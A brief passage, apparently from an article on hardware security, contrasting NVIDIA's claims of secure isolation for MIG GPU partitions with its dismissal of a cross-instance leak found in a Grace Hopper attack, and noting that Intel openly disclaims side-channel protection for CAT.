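Customers also can't easily tell which leaks NVIDIA's security promise covers. NVIDIA advertises MIG as secure isolation, but it responded to the Grace Hopper attack by saying that a coarse leak between instances was not a security issue. Intel, by contrast, has said plainly that it does not intend CAT to stop side channels.
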